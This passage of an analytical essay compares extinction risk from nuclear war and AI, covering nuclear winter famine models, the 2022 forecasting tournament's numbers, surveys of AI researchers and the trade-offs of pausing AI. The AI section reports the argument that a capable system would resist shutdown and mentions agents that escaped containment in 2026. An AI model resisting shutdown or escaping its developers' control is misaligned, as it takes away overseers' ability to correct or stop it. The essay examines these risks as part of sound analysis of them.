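The worst estimates of the harm from nuclear war are based on famine. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where rain could not wash it out. The soot would spread around the world and block sunlight for years, so harvests would fail even in countries far from the fighting. In *Global food insecurity and famine*, Xia, Robock and colleagues modelled six wars that produced 5 million to 150 million tonnes of soot. Rutgers' *Even a nuclear conflict between new nuclear states would decimate crop production* reports their estimate that more than five billion people would starve after a full-scale war between America and Russia. PreventionWeb's *Simulating unthinkable models show nuclear winter food production plunge* describes another model, in which world corn production falls by 7% after a regional war and by 80% after a global one.

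Such totals depend heavily on what survivors do. The estimate of about six billion deaths in Physics Today (2026) assumes that international trade stops and that each country feeds only as many people as it can keep active. It also makes some optimistic assumptions, such as that nobody wastes food and that people eat much of the grain now fed to animals. If trade continued and farmers quickly switched to hardier crops, far fewer people might die.

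The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review Congress requested in 2021, finds the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how people would respond. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) describes scientists as divided. If the estimated amount of soot could be three times too high, and so could the estimated share of people who starve for a given amount of soot, the estimated death toll could be nine times too high. But even a ninth of five billion is more than 500 million people, so the case that nuclear war could cause mass death does not depend on the most pessimistic models.

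Human extinction is much harder to derive from these models. Most targets are in the northern hemisphere, and some people live on remote islands and in the Arctic, in places that would not be targeted.

### How AI could cause a catastrophe

One fear is that someone will use AI to make a weapon, such as an engineered virus. Another is that developers will build a system that plans and hacks better than they do and pursues aims they did not intend. Such a system would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not achieve its aims once it was off.

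AI could also help to start a nuclear war. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, AI in early-warning systems could act faster than people can think. AI might also find the submarines a country relies on for retaliation, though the essay says it will probably help hide them too, for instance by running decoys. A nuclear war that began this way would count as a harm from both AI and nuclear weapons, so the two risks are not entirely separate.

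The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the early steps of these arguments better than the last ones. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, asked biosecurity experts to estimate the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Most expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the study came out. However, 100,000 deaths is far short of human extinction, so these estimates don't show how likely extinction is.

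On loss of control, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a leading developer can fail to contain its agents, but not that the agents could survive a determined effort to shut them down. The claim that a more capable system could do so still rests on argument. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that month that the smarter species tends to dominate, which he said is why humans keep other animals in zoos. His comparison leaves out that people design AI systems and choose how to train them, whereas animals had no such influence over humans.

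*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford, suggests that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear attack, because its harm would spread through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. The paper's examples, disinformation and political polarisation, are far less severe than extinction. But the idea also fits more serious dangers, such as the failure of networks that hospitals and food suppliers depend on.

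### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is useful for this comparison because the same people forecast both nuclear and AI risk. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Because a correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded, the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments and accurate guesses about other participants' answers.

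A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100.

| Forecasters | Nuclear catastrophe | AI catastrophe | Nuclear extinction | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 2.13% | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Specialists in each technology | 8% | 12% | 0.55% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Both can be true if a larger share of AI catastrophes would end in extinction. Dividing their median estimate for extinction by their median for catastrophe puts that share at about 2% for nuclear war and 18% for AI, though this method is only a rough guide. One likely reason for the difference is that an AI, unlike a bomb, could hunt for survivors.

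The specialists' row combines AI experts' forecasts about AI with 13 nuclear experts' forecasts about nuclear war, so it does not show how either group ranked the two dangers. But the AI experts' figures for AI are higher than those any of the tournament's expert groups gave for nuclear war. The 12% is the least reliable number in the table, because it comes from You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which gets two other figures from the tournament wrong.

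The superforecasters' numbers imply more expected deaths from AI than from nuclear war if a catastrophe short of extinction would kill less than about 14% of people, and fewer if it would kill more. If such a catastrophe killed only the minimum 10%, the expected number of deaths would be about 44 million for AI and 37 million for nuclear war in a world of eight billion people. If it killed 30%, the figures would be about 72 million and 100 million. Anyone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will put AI first in both cases.

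### How far to trust the numbers

The tournament persuaded hardly anyone. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the experts ended with a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the superforecasters with 1%. Readers pointed out in the comments that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement is very worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. On the other side, Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster, as saying that many of the others dismissed recent progress in AI as hype and that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

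AI has since progressed faster than the sceptics expected. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. It reached that level in July 2025. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers, and that accuracy had no clear relation to people's views on long-term risk. The superforecasters also had reasons for calm besides their doubts about AI's speed. When the organisers told them to assume human-level AI by 2070, their median probability of extinction rose only to 1%.

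Later estimates are mostly higher. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between the summers of 2022 and 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was 5% among researchers asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 10% among others asked about the same outcome happening because people could not control AI. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the wording must have affected the answers or the groups must have differed by chance.

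The public's estimates are even less stable. In a survey alongside the 2022 tournament, ordinary people gave nuclear war a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 2% chance of causing extinction. When the organisers asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold.

Questions about worry are probably a better guide to how the public ranks the two risks. In a YouGov poll of April 2023, about two-thirds of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons could end the human race, and just under half were concerned that AI could. The incidents of 2026 may have narrowed the gap since then. Even the 2023 figure for AI is remarkably high for a technology that had not yet done anything of the kind. But the polls of the 1940s showed that worried voters do not necessarily support any particular remedy.

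### Judgement in place of physics

Sceptics can fairly object that no physical model lies behind a figure such as 3%. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (LA-602) states its assumptions and calculates a safety factor, which later physicists could test with accelerators. An AI researcher who says 3% and one who says 30% have no comparable experiment to settle their disagreement.

Estimates of nuclear risk have some of the same weakness, because physicists can calculate what a bomb does to a city but not whether a president will use one. The tournament's forecasters looked for a historical rate and mostly settled on zero. Some used the rule of three, which says with 95% confidence that an event that hasn't happened in n years has a yearly chance of at most about 3/n. After 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, that limit is 3.9% a year. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the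 total risk could then be anywhere from almost zero to about 95%. One team said the choice of base rate could change the answer tenfold or more.

The objection still identifies a real difference. Experts disagree about how likely nuclear war is and how bad a nuclear winter would be, but nobody disputes that the weapons work, whereas experts on AI also disagree about whether the catastrophe they fear is possible. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures for AI, but it does not make the risk small. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is more than a thousand times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton, and Compton would have worried most about the lack of a model.

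### The cost of giving up AI's benefits

A country that decides not to build nuclear weapons gives up little that its citizens would miss, and the NPT allows it to keep its nuclear power stations. Limits on AI could mean giving up far more if, as Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, a deeper understanding of the world gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it.

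The harm from delay could be large enough to change the decision. About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to 30 million preventable deaths, or 0.375% of a world population of eight billion. Counting only people alive now, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.375 percentage points. That is nearly all of the risk on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, but only an eighth of it on the AI experts' estimate of 3%.

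So the benefits are a serious objection to a long pause for someone who thinks the risk is small, but a much weaker one for someone who accepts the experts' figure. The example also overstates the benefits lost to a delay, because new medicines would still need trials and factories, and superintelligence would not save 30 million people in its first year. It understates the risk by leaving out future generations and every disaster short of extinction. Many limits would also sacrifice fewer of the benefits than a full year's delay, since doctors and scientists could keep using existing models while developers held back more powerful ones.

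### An advantage that may not level off

Once a country can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, another thousand warheads hardly improve its position, so it can agree to a limit without feeling much weaker. One difference Klyman and Piliero list between nuclear weapons and AI is that AI's advantages don't plateau. A country with better AI might get better weapons, faster research and a richer economy, and still have reason to want more. It would then lose something by accepting a limit at any level, and its rival would gain by cheating.

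This is a strong argument that AI will be harder to limit, but it does little to weaken the case for urgency, because a lead that keeps growing in value makes it more important to agree before anyone gets ahead. The plateau in the value of nuclear weapons also produced little restraint by itself. America and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of warheads, far more than they needed for retaliation.

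The advantage may also be smaller or shorter-lived than the argument assumes. The Modern War Institute's essay cites Jeffrey Ding's finding that a country's ability to absorb a technology such as electricity often mattered more than its ability to invent one. It also predicts that decisive leads in the contest between hiding and finding weapons will be brief and hard to recognise. If James Fearon is right that even advanced AI could not disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, the threat of nuclear retaliation will continue to limit what a country can achieve with a lead in AI.

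In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". If that is true, AI stops being an advantage to its owner once the owner can no longer control it, and each country would do best to stop before that point, whatever its rival did. But nobody knows where that point is, and a government that feared defeat might risk going past it.
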